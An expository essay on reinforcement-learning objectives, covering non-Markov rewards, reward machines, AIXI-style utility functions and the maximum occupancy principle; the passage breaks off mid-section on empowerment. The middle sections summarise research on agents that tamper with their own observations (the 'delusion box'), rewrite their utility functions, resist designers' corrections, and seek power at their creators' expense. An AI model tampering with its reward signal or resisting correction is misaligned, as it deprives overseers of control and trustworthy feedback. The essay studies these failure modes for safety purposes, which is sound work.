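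$$\begin{aligned} AA:&\quad r_1(A) + r_2(A) = 0 \qquad & AB:&\quad r_1(A) + r_2(B) = 1\\ BB:&\quad r_1(B) + r_2(B) = 0 \qquad & BA:&\quad r_1(B) + r_2(A) = 1 \end{aligned}$$

The scores of AA and BB together contain the same four rewards as the scores of AB and BA together, so the two sums would have to be equal. But the first sum is 0 and the second is 2, so the scores can't be sums of single-step rewards. Discounting the second pick doesn't help, because it only rescales $r_2$. Multiplying $r_2$ by a positive factor that depends on the first pick doesn't help either. The better second pick is whichever option wasn't picked first, but a positive factor can't change which option has the higher $r_2$.

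A policy without memory has to use the same probabilities both times. If it picks A with probability $p$, its two picks differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5. An agent that remembers its first pick can always choose the other option second and score 1.

Adding one bit of memory to the state, recording whether the agent has already picked B, is enough to restore a Markov reward. Picking B earns +1 if the agent hasn't picked it before and −1 if it has, and picking A always earns 0. The totals are then 0 for AA, 0 + 1 for AB, 1 + 0 for BA and 1 − 1 for BB, as required. The policy "pick B if you haven't yet, otherwise A" scores 1 and depends only on the enlarged state.

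A designer might instead add a bit that records the step number, then reward A on the first pick and B on the second. The agent would learn AB and score 1 every time. But these rewards give BA the lowest total, although it should tie for the highest. If A were unavailable on the first pick, the agent would pick B, then pick B again for its reward, and score 0. So rewards can lead to one of the best policies without reproducing the score, but the agent may then choose badly when circumstances change.

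Abel and colleagues proved that such failures also occur beyond scores of this kind. They considered three ways to state a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then switching between them is optimal too.

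Another of their examples is less of a problem for rewards. In it, the goal is for the agent to take a particular action in a state it never reaches. A policy that would take this action produces the same trajectories as one that wouldn't, so no reward can favour it. As Bowling and colleagues observe, a goal about trajectories can't separate the two policies either.

Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. They ran one on 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a designer would meet the problem,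 but it does show that the failures are not confined to a few contrived cases.

These algorithms apply to a given environment, whereas the fifth axiom covers all conceivable trajectories. A reward may therefore work in one environment even if the goal violates the axiom. For example, rewarding B is enough if the first pick is always A, and rewarding A is enough if it is always B, but no single reward for A and B works in both cases. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

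### Adding memory to the state

The bit that records whether the agent has picked B is a small reward machine. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes one as a finite set of memory states with a starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events occur, and a rule for issuing rewards. Pairing the agent's observation with the correct memory state makes the environment Markov again.

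*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a larger example. An agent has to complete the stages of a mining job in a prescribed order and reach a marketplace without stepping on a trap. It then receives a reward of 1 if it collected gold and 1.1 if it collected platinum. This reward depends on events many steps earlier, but the reward machine only has to store the stage reached and the metal collected.

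An ordinary reward machine always gives the same reward for the same transition, so it can't represent noisy rewards, such as a price that varies from day to day. The paper proposes a stochastic version that can. The average price would be enough to rank policies by their expected score. I expect the noise to matter more when an algorithm has to infer the machine from observed rewards.

The memory can belong to the designer instead of the agent. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent does. If the preferences satisfy the axioms on the designer's observations, the designer can compute a correct reward at each step and pass it to the agent. The agent may still need its own memory to act well. In the two-picks example, an agent without memory would receive the right rewards but score at most 0.5 on average.

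Memory can become necessary even if every part of a goal has Markov rewards. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that values both work and play. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns:

| Plan | Total |
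|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers every day, so it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table. Work and play each satisfy the fifth axiom, but their sum doesn't, because a step multiplies the future value of play by 0.5 and that of work by 0.9.

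In Pitis's solution, the agent keeps track of each objective's remaining weight. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The combined reward is no longer Markov in the original state, but it is once the state includes the weights.

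### Can an agent learn the values of remembered states?

Enlarging the state brings back the objection that a state containing the whole past never recurs. Abel and colleagues give a similar reason for concentrating on Markov rewards, which is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. After 100 picks between A and B, there are $2^{100}$ possible histories, about $10^{30}$, and no agent will see more than a tiny fraction of them.

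But for many scores, most of these histories don't need separate values. Pitis groups histories together if they end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. The agent then only has to remember the group. One bit is enough for the two-picks score, and 100 enlarged states are enough for a courier with 50 possible positions and two depots. In the example of work and play, Pitis's method adds one number per objective, while storing the last $H$ steps could multiply the number of states by a factor exponential in $H$.

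How well this works depends on the score. If a run scores 1 when it contains equally many As and Bs, the agent has to remember the difference between the two counts, so the number of groups grows in proportion to the length of the run. If a robot loses a point whenever it enters a room it has already visited, it has to remember which rooms it has visited, and with 30 rooms there can be up to about a billion such sets. The objection is serious for scores like the second, even though the rule is simple to state.

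Large agents use neural networks to estimate the value of a new state from similar ones, so they don't rely on seeing exactly the same state again. A recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, can also learn its own summary of the past. This is how a chatbot can respond sensibly to a conversation nobody has had before.

Generalisation works only if similar histories have similar values. Suppose a run of 100 picks, each A or B, scores 1 if the number of Bs is odd and 0 otherwise. Changing any single pick changes the score, so the most similar histories always have opposite scores. A network that estimates a history's value from similar histories would learn nothing useful here. Adding one bit to the state, to record whether the count so far is odd, makes the reward Markov and the task easy. A compact summary of the history, if one can be found, can therefore work where generalising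 from the raw history fails.

Learning can be inefficient even when the summary is known. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) notes that one can combine a reward machine and its environment into a single Markov decision process and run a standard algorithm on it. But an algorithm that ignores how the two fit together wastes experience. For example, it would have to learn twice that a corridor floor is slippery, once for when the courier came from depot A and once for depot B, even though the floor is equally slippery in both cases.

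## What can replace an external reward as the agent's objective?

A designer can build a rule for scoring trajectories into the agent, instead of turning the scores into rewards and sending them to the agent one step at a time. The agent then uses the rule to compare the trajectories it expects. Most of the theory about such agents comes from universal artificial intelligence, the study of idealised agents that can learn to act in any environment a computer could simulate.

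### A score in place of AIXI's rewards

The central model in this field is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a reward. The environment is unknown at the start, so AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it receives. A program $n$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-n}$, so one 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI discards every program whose output disagrees with what it has received so far, then picks the action with the highest total reward on a weighted average over the remaining programs. No computer can calculate this average exactly, so AIXI is a theoretical ideal.

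In Hibbard's formula for the value of a trajectory so far, $u(h)$ is the utility of trajectory $h$. AIXI is the special case in which $u(h)$ is the latest reward in $h$, and the reward appears nowhere else in the formula. Replacing $u$ gives an agent that learns and plans in the same way but has a different objective. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes several that need no external reward. A goal-seeking agent gets $u(h) = 1$ at the moment its observations show that it has reached its goal and 0 at all other times, and each step of delay halves the weight. A prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A knowledge-seeking agent gets more for trajectories that it considered improbable beforehand, because these rule out more of the possible environments.

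The score of a whole trajectory is then the weighted sum of the utilities along the way. Since $u$ can depend on everything that has happened so far, it can also capture goals that no Markov reward can express, such as the courier's.

Wyeth and Hutter score each trajectory as a whole and also remove the step-by-step utilities, so their agent's environment produces only observations. Their motive is partly safety. They argue that AIXI would seek power, even at its creators' expense, no matter what rewards they gave it, so agents whose goals a user can specify are worth studying. Changing the score doesn't remove this problem by itself, because power is useful for many other goals too.

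### Which scores allow a best policy?

A score without an upper limit can make every policy look equally good. Suppose an agent considers environments numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Environment $k$ has probability $2^{-k}$ and gives a score of $4^k$, so it contributes $2^k$ to the expected score. The first ten environments together contribute 2,046, and adding more increases the total without limit. If this happens under every policy, the agent can't use expected scores to choose a policy.

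Giving the generous environments lower probabilities doesn't always avoid this. De Blanc (2009) proves in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that it fails if the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability with a computable lower limit, and if the score is computable, unbounded and based on the agent's perceptions. A short program can describe an enormous number, so the scores can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Infinitely many environments then each contribute at least 1 to the expected score of any policy. The expectation is therefore infinite or undefined, and always undefined if the score also has no lower limit. More experience doesn't help, because some environments that fit all the evidence so far still give enormous scores later.

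De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem, including a smaller set of possible environments or a score that no computer can calculate. The simplest is to bound the score, but fitting it into a limited range can change the agent's choices. Suppose the agent must choose between a guaranteed score of 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble has the higher average, 5. If the designer replaces every score $U$ by $U/(1+U)$, which never exceeds 1, the guaranteed option is worth 0.80 and the gamble only about 0.45, so the agent now prefers the guaranteed option.

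Even a bounded score may not have a best policy. The earlier button gives a score of $1 - 1/n$ for a press at step $n$ and zero if the agent never presses it, so no policy is best, because a later press always scores more. If the designer multiplies the score by $0.9^n$, the best policy is to press at step 4, for a score of about 0.49, because waiting longer lowers the score.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that their continuity requirement, which limits the effect of very late events on the score, guarantees a best policy. Discounted sums meet this requirement. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that if the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, the scores of two trajectories that share their first $n$ steps differ by at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is about 0.05 after 50 steps, on a scale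 that goes up to 10. If the possible actions and observations are finite in number, a continuous score is also bounded, so de Blanc's problem can't arise.

However, a score can have a best policy without being continuous. For example, a score of 1 if the agent never presses a button and 0 if it ever does is not continuous, but the best policy is clearly never to press it. Requiring continuity therefore excludes some sensible goals of the form "never do this".

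General scores raise another difficulty because some programs in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions partway through a run, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. One can treat the missing probability as the chance that the run ends. The earlier two-action example used this interpretation, with always taking action 1 worth 1 and always taking action 2 worth 2/3.

Wyeth and Hutter suggest that one could treat the missing probability as ignorance about how the run continues, and they examine an agent that assumes the worst continuation. In the example, the lowest possible reward is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 then has value 4/3, which makes it the better policy. They don't claim that such pessimism is justified. The example shows that a score and a set of predictions may not determine what the agent should do until someone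 also decides how to interpret the missing probability.

### Scores from probabilities and from examples

So far the designer has had to write the score. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, try to derive one from a system's behaviour. They start from the idea that an observer may see purpose in a system that has no reward signal, because some trajectories are more likely than others. They require that a reward be a real number, that the reward for two events together equal the reward for one plus the reward for the other given the first, and that a more probable event have a higher reward.

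Only one kind of formula satisfies all three:

$$r(x \mid y) = k \log P(x \mid y), \qquad k > 0$$

The logarithm is needed because probabilities multiply while rewards add. If a trajectory's first step has probability 0.5 and its second has probability 0.8 given the first, the trajectory has probability 0.4. With natural logarithms and $k = 1$, the rewards are −0.693 and −0.223, and their sum, −0.916, is the logarithm of 0.4. The reward for an event is thus the negative of how surprising it is. Ortega and Braun define the utility of a trajectory as its average reward per step, so that long trajectories don't automatically score worse than short ones.

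On average, a system gets the highest utility when its behaviour is the most predictable. For an agent in an environment, the expected reward falls as the agent's actions and the environment become less predictable, and as the mismatch between the environment and the agent's predictions grows. Ortega and Braun illustrate this with an agent that guesses the tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. As the agent learns the coin's bias, the mismatch shrinks towards zero, but the coin's randomness still lowers the expected reward by about 0.33 per toss, in natural-log units.

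The weak point is the requirement that more probable events be more desirable. A robot that drops its parcel in nine runs out of ten would get −0.11 for dropping it and −2.30 for delivering it. These scores describe what the robot usually does, which isn't what most people mean by a goal. If training reverses the two frequencies, the scores swap too. A score computed from the agent's current behaviour can therefore change during training, as can path entropy, which rewards unpredictable trajectories instead.

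The conversion does give a fixed score if the probabilities come from a target that doesn't change. Ortega and Braun construct such a target from given desirabilities $d$ by making each outcome's probability proportional to $e^{\alpha d}$. For outcomes with desirabilities of 10, 4 and 0, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ gives probabilities of about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. With $\alpha = 1$, the best outcome's probability is more than 0.99. But someone has to supply the desirabilities and choose $\alpha$, so the score no longer comes from the system's behaviour.

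Akira Pyinya's proposal, Algorithmic Common Intelligence, takes the probabilities from examples of good behaviour. It is best read as a sketch, because the forum posts that present it, which include *ACI#8*, also include one about a failed derivation, and Pyinya has warned that the older posts may contain many errors. A possible world is a description of everything that happens to the agent and its environment, and its value is its probability of being "the right thing". The agent estimates this probability from how likely the possible world is as a continuation of the examples, using the same preference for short programs as AIXI. If the examples are the digits 0101010101, a continuation with more alternating digits has a higher value than one with only zeros.

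Once the examples are fixed, every continuation of a given length has a fixed value, so this value is a kind of trajectory score. The continuations being compared must have the same length, because each additional step can only lower the probability. If the agent predicts every step with probability 0.99, a continuation of 100 steps has a probability of only about 0.37.

Pyinya argues that such an agent would not take extreme measures to reach its goal, because those measures would be part of the possible world and would make it less like the examples. This is plausible for measures that clearly conflict with the examples. It is less reassuring in situations unlike any of the examples, where the prediction could be badly wrong. The method also can't distinguish what is right from what is common. If most drivers in the examples go slightly too fast, speeding is the likely continuation, and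 the agent will count it as right unless someone selects the examples more carefully.

### An agent that can alter its observations

An agent that acts in the physical world may be able to interfere with its own sensors. Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent that can change each observation before the agent receives it. The agent programs the device as part of its action. At first the device passes everything on unchanged.

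For a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward is part of the observation, so the device can turn every reward into 1, the maximum. The agent isn't certain that the device exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using the device. Using the device is worth at least $p$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, since without a device the reward could be no more than 1. The agent therefore uses the device at the latest when

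$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, it is enough for the agent to be about 67% sure that the device exists. If honest work brings 0.9, the agent has less to gain and may need to be about 91% sure. As the agent explores and finds more evidence of the device, its confidence passes either threshold.

Replacing the reward with another score doesn't necessarily stop an agent from using the device constantly. The goal-seeking agent programs the device to show it the observations that count as success, and the prediction-seeking agent programs it to show an easily predictable sequence. Ring and Orseau argue that only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use, since it learns little from observations it produces itself. They present these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

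The goal-seeking agent fails because its score depends only on what it observes. De Blanc compares such a score to caring about your perception of family and friends rather than the people themselves. A trajectory also records the agent's actions, including the program it gave to the device, so a score based on the trajectory can distinguish "success after switching on the device" from "success". Everitt and colleagues call this the main advantage of utility functions over rewards.

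Hibbard uses the actions in another way. His agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes the score from the model's estimate of what is really happening:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, m)\, u_m(h, z)$$

Here $m$ is the learned model, $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states, and $u_m(h,z)$ is the score if $z$ is the true sequence. An agent whose score depends on a hidden state usually does better if it knows that state, so it has a reason to keep its sensors working.

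In one example, the environment contains a switch that moves to a random position every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the switch's next position. By watching the switch, it can be right on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, averaging 0.875. If it replaces its observations with invented ones, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5.

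Hibbard notes that he has shown this only for examples. The incentive also depends on the environment being partly unpredictable. In a deterministic environment that the agent has already learned, observations don't improve its estimates, so the score gives it no reason to keep its sensors accurate.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe an agent that treats rewards as evidence for learning a utility function instead of maximising the rewards themselves. They use "wireheading" to mean taking a shortcut to the reward sensor. A constraint on the agent's actions, defined in terms of its beliefs, removes the incentive to tamper with the reward signal.

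### An agent that can rewrite its score

The score is also stored in memory. The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* points out that this part of memory could be changed by accident, by programmers trying to correct a mistake, or by the agent trying to wirehead. An agent that can foresee such a change needs a rule for judging what happens afterward.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. After each move, it gets a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the move was legal and whether someone has just won. A bug in the interface lets the agent enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on its value function, and Everitt and colleagues compare three such functions.

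An agent with a hedonistic value function scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have by then. An agent with an ignorant value function uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will continue even after a modification. An agent with a realistic value function also uses its present utility function, but predicts how it would act after the modification.

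To see the difference in numbers, suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step as long as it keeps its utility function. After the command, every move seems equally good to it, so it plays carelessly and earns only 0.1 per step by the original standard. The first move is the same in both cases, and the discount factor is 0.9. Keeping the utility function is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 under all three value functions. They disagree about the command:

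| Value function | Score for the future | Policy assumed for the future | Keep | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonistic** | Altered | Present | 6 | 10 |
| **Ignorant** | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| **Realistic** | Present | Altered | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent expects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10, so it enters the command. The ignorant agent values entering and not entering the command equally, so it may enter it by accident. The realistic agent expects 0.6 for the first move and 0.1 for every later one, for a discounted total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so it leaves its utility function alone. Measured by the original utility function, the hedonistic agent also achieves 1.5.

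The realistic calculation is the ordinary use of a trajectory score, in which the score stays fixed while the forecast reflects every change in the policy. In the hedonistic calculation, the score changes along with the policy, so the agent can raise its value without improving any game.

Hibbard had proved that an agent using a realistic value function would not modify itself if it only makes changes that are strict improvements. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition. They prove that if the agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under the original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches.

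The proof requires exact optimisation, and small errors can grow. Suppose the agent accepts any choice whose value is within 0.01 of the best. A successor's loss starts one step later, so it is discounted by a factor of 0.9, and the agent will accept a successor that loses up to 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. That loss may come from the successor choosing an even worse successor, and so on. After 66 such steps the permitted loss exceeds 10, the value of a perfect run, so the latest version could be useless. Discounted back to the first step, the total loss is still only 0.01. An agent that couldn't replace itself would apply the original 0.01 limit at every step.

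The realistic chess agent won't change its utility function, but it may still corrupt its observations. If that function simply reads the reward, the agent may alter the chess program to report constant wins. Ring and Orseau consider a reinforcement-learning agent that has a delusion box and whose code the environment can change. Once the box supplies the maximum reward at every step, the agent can do worse only if its code is altered. They argue that, in a simple case, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

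A realistic value function also has a serious drawback. The agent makes the same comparison of 6 with 1.5 whether the new utility function comes from a bug or from designers who have noticed that the old one was wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will resist correction. They add that an agent that is supposed to learn its utility function over time may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges every later version of itself by its current utility function.

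### Has the designer's choice only moved?

These agents do without an external reward, but in every proposal here that is meant to make an agent do a particular job, the designer still decides what counts as good. Someone has to pick the examples for Algorithmic Common Intelligence or supply the desirabilities for a target distribution. Even a knowledge-seeking agent, which has no task, pursues knowledge because its designer chose that score.

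Hibbard's agent doesn't know its environment at the start, so its score has to refer to things it hasn't yet found. He suggests that the designer describe these things, for example by giving the name, address and photographs of a person whose health matters, and that the agent match the descriptions to something in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard considers it impossible to define such a score when nothing is known about the environment. He argues that a reward signal doesn't avoid this problem, because knowing that a signal accurately indicates what the agent should do is already significant knowledge about the environment.

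Moving the choice still has practical effects. A scoring rule inside the agent can take account of the agent's actions and of hidden states, which a reward based on a sensor reading may miss. The designer can also apply the rule to imagined trajectories before the agent acts. However, a reward signal lets a person respond to behaviour that nobody foresaw, while a fixed rule will keep giving high scores to a loophole. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to choose a good utility function, and note that protection against self-modification helps little if the original function is bad.

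### Does every behaviour maximise some score?

Another objection is that trajectory scores are too flexible to explain anything. For any deterministic policy, Everitt and colleagues define a utility that is 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy would pick, and 0 otherwise. The policy then gets the maximum utility at every step, so it is optimal. For example, a robot that repeatedly drives into a wall is optimal under a utility that rewards driving into that wall. A score that gives every trajectory the same number makes every policy optimal.

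So the claim that an agent maximises some trajectory score does not by itself rule out any behaviour. A score copied from the policy contains the same information as the policy. It also makes planning pointless, because the best action at each step is the one the policy specifies, whatever happens later.

The claim becomes informative once we limit what the score may depend on. Suppose a robot chooses coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee, and each time pays the same small fee to get its choice. If the score depends only on the drink and the fee, coffee must score more than tea, tea more than juice, and juice more than coffee, which is impossible. If the score may also depend on which drinks were on offer, every choice the robot made can score 1 without contradiction. Requiring rewards to be Markov is another limit, and Abel and colleagues found that it rules out some sets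 of policies.

Another test is to use the same score in more than one environment. If a robot's score depends on how quickly it reaches a door, we can predict that it will take a new route after someone moves a table into its way. A score copied from the old route gives no prediction for the rearranged room unless the recorded behavior already includes what the robot does there.

The objection is therefore strongest against someone who fits a score to finished behaviour, and weaker against a designer who writes the score first. If a robot is scored for driving into a wall and starts to avoid the wall, the scoring rule stays the same and the robot scores 0. If the list were rewritten to match every new policy, the score would be empty even as a design, because the robot would get full marks whatever it did, like the chess agent after it has entered the command.

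## Can the score itself depend on the policy?

A score can depend on the policy without giving every behaviour the maximum score. For example, some agents score higher for doing what their own policy makes unlikely. Changing the policy then changes the scores of trajectories, but some policies still do much better than others.

Such scores are intrinsic because they need no task reward, but some intrinsic scores don't depend on the policy. For example, the knowledge-seeking agent's score for a trajectory stays the same when the agent adopts another policy.

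### A score for unlikely choices

Animals often move, play and explore when no reward is in sight. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that this is the goal of behaviour and not a means to something else. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to use as much as it can of the space of possible future actions and states. Food matters only because a starved agent can't keep moving. The return of a trajectory is

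$$U_\pi(\tau) = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\alpha \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \beta \ln p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

A step scores more if the policy was unlikely to take that action, or if the environment was unlikely to respond as it did. The weights $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$ set how much each kind of improbability counts.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, and an agent chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A scores $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ and B scores $-\ln 0.1 = 2.303$, so the average is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. If the agent changes both probabilities to 0.5, A and B each score 0.693, and so the average is also 0.693. B's score drops by 70%, even though the action and its result haven't changed.

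This return therefore fails the test for an ordinary one, since a change of policy changes the number for the same completed run. A record of the states and actions is no longer enough to compute it. One also needs the probabilities that the policy gave to those actions, as one does when scoring a language model's answers by the model's own confidence. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid \pi)\, U_\pi(\tau)$$

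where the policy appears twice, once in the weights and once in the score.

An agent that treated the scores 0.105 and 2.303 as fixed would always choose B and expect 2.303 each time. But an action with probability 1 scores $-\ln 1 = 0$, so the agent would get 0. The old scores are approximately correct for small changes in the policy, but the error grows with the size of the change. For example, moving one percentage point of probability from A to B should add about 0.01 × (2.303 − 0.105) = 0.022 according to the old scores, and the true gain is 0.021.

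The occupancy score makes the even mixture the single best policy, which no fixed score can do. If A and B had fixed scores, the average score would change linearly with the probability of choosing B, so it would be highest when the agent always chose A or always chose B. If the two scores were equal, every mixture would be equally good.

### Why the score is a logarithm

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the formula from three conditions on the "occupancy gain" $C(p)$ from following a path of probability $p$:

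1. The gain is smaller for more probable paths.
2. The gain changes smoothly with the probability, with a continuous first derivative.
3. The average gain from a path of two steps is the sum of the average gains from its steps.

They prove that only $C(p) = -k \ln p$, with $k > 0$, meets all three conditions. The third condition rules out most other functions. Suppose an agent makes two fair choices between two options, so each of the four paths has probability 0.25. The simpler rule $C(p) = 1 - p$ gives 0.75 for a path but 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for its steps. With $k = 1$, the logarithm gives 1.386 for both the path and the sum of its steps.

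Ortega and Braun derived the same formula with the opposite sign because they required more probable events to be more desirable. Additivity therefore accounts for the logarithm, but the sign depends on whether one assumes that rare or common behaviour is better. The theorem doesn't justify either assumption, so a reader who sees no merit in unlikely behaviour has no reason to accept the first condition.

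Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also define "intrinsic" in their own way, calling a reward intrinsic if it depends on the policy or on the transition probabilities, and extrinsic if it depends on neither. An intrinsic reward can therefore change as the agent improves its policy or learns about its environment. Under this definition, a reward of 1 for every step an animal stays alive is extrinsic, even though the signal arises inside the animal.

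The word "or" in the definition covers two different cases. Without the action term, the score for each step is $-\ln p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Making a floor slippery would change the score of walking across it, but changing the policy would not. Bowling and colleagues define goals as independent of both the policy and the environment, so their definition excludes the action term because it depends on the policy and the transition term because it depends on the environment.

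### A value function for a changing score

An agent can still forecast this score with a Bellman equation:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[-\alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \beta \ln p(s' \mid s, a) + \gamma V_\pi(s')\right]$$

In the ordinary equation, the policy's probabilities weight the possible rewards, but here they also determine the rewards themselves. The equation still works because the score for a step depends on the policy only through its probabilities in the current state, which are available when the agent computes that state's value.

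The value $V_\pi(s)$ can also be written as the discounted sum of the entropies of future actions, weighted by $\alpha$, and of future transitions, weighted by $\beta$. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. The entropy of the next action is the average of $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, so it is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and $\ln n$ if it picks evenly among $n$ actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the optimal value function is unique and that their procedure for computing it converges from any permitted starting point.

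If $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and transitions are deterministic, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V^*(s')}$, where $s'$ is the state the action leads to. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a room where it will always have four equally good actions, and the other leads to a dead end where it can only stay put. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the room is worth $\ln 4/(1 - 0.9) = 13.86$ and the dead end is worth 0, so the agent picks the dead end about once in 262,000 times. Choosing evenly between the doors would give it more entropy now, but much less later.

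A preference for variety can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. For example, the agent avoids death without a separate reward for survival, because death is a state with only one "action" forever and so has a value of 0.

The preference for states with many actions makes the score sensitive to how the designer lists the actions. Suppose a panel has two buttons, and someone adds a third that does the same thing as the second. The agent can't achieve anything new, but its maximum action entropy rises from $\ln 2 = 0.693$ to $\ln 3 = 1.099$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues treat the number of available actions as a real feature of a situation, as it often is when a wall blocks some of a body's movements. When they gave their agent the same nine actions in every living state, its behaviour changed.

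One way to try to remove this sensitivity is to compare the policy with one that picks evenly among the available actions. The score for a state is its action entropy minus the logarithm of the number of available actions. The highest possible score is 0 in every state, including death, so the agent has no reason to stay alive. In a test with this score, the agent acted at random and soon died.

### Food, a predator and a noisy room

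Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a grid of four rooms, each five by five squares, connected by narrow openings. Each room had food in one corner. An agent could step to any neighbouring square, including diagonally, or stay where it was. Each step used one unit of energy. The agent could store at most 100 units and died if it ran out.

The experiment compared three agents. The occupancy agent had $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The survival agent got a reward of 1 for each step alive and a bonus 100,000 times smaller for reaching food. It also acted at random with probability 0.45, which added variety to its behavior while still letting it survive as long as the occupancy agent. The third agent always moved at random. Episodes could last up to 50,000 steps.

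The occupancy agent explored all four rooms, and it visited every square unless food supplied very little energy. The survival agent spent most of its time near one food source. The random agent died before it had seen much of the grid. When the occupancy agent ran low on energy, it headed for food with little or no randomness, and on some squares its best policy allowed only one action.

The survival agent had no reason to visit other rooms, so it is unsurprising that it didn't. The comparison is useful because both agents lived equally long. The occupancy agent achieved its variety without shortening its life because it acted unpredictably only when that was safe. The survival agent took random actions at the same rate in every state.

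A second experiment put a mouse in an arena with a safe home, one food source, an obstacle and a cat that tended to chase it. Both kinds of agent learned to lure the cat around the obstacle and reach the food. The occupancy agent circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while up to 90% of the survival agent's circuits were clockwise.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the other half of the score by making one of the four rooms noisy. Whatever the agent did there, it moved to a random neighbouring square or stayed put. When $\beta > 0$, this randomness raises the agent's score. On a square with nine possible outcomes and $\beta = 0.3$, it adds 0.3 × ln 9 = 0.66 per step, while the agent's own choice can add at most ln 9 = 2.20.

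A larger $\beta$ made the agent spend more time in the noisy room, and a discount factor closer to 1 made it spend less. The agent's moves had no reliable effect in that room, so it couldn't count on reaching food. An agent that looked far enough ahead gave up the extra score to avoid starving, but it would not have had this reason to leave if food had been guaranteed in the noisy room.

The same term can make an agent appear kind. In another simulation, an agent could open or close a fence around a randomly moving pet. With $\beta = 0$, it left the fence open about half the time, since working the lever was just one more action. With $\beta = 1$, it left the fence open nearly all the time, because a free pet's movements are less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the score measures unpredictability, not the pet's welfare, so the agent would just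 as readily release a harmful animal that moved the same way.

### Empowerment and the free energy principle

Two older proposals also do without a task reward. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. For a state $s$, it is

$$E_n(s) = \max_{q}\, I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s_t = s)$$

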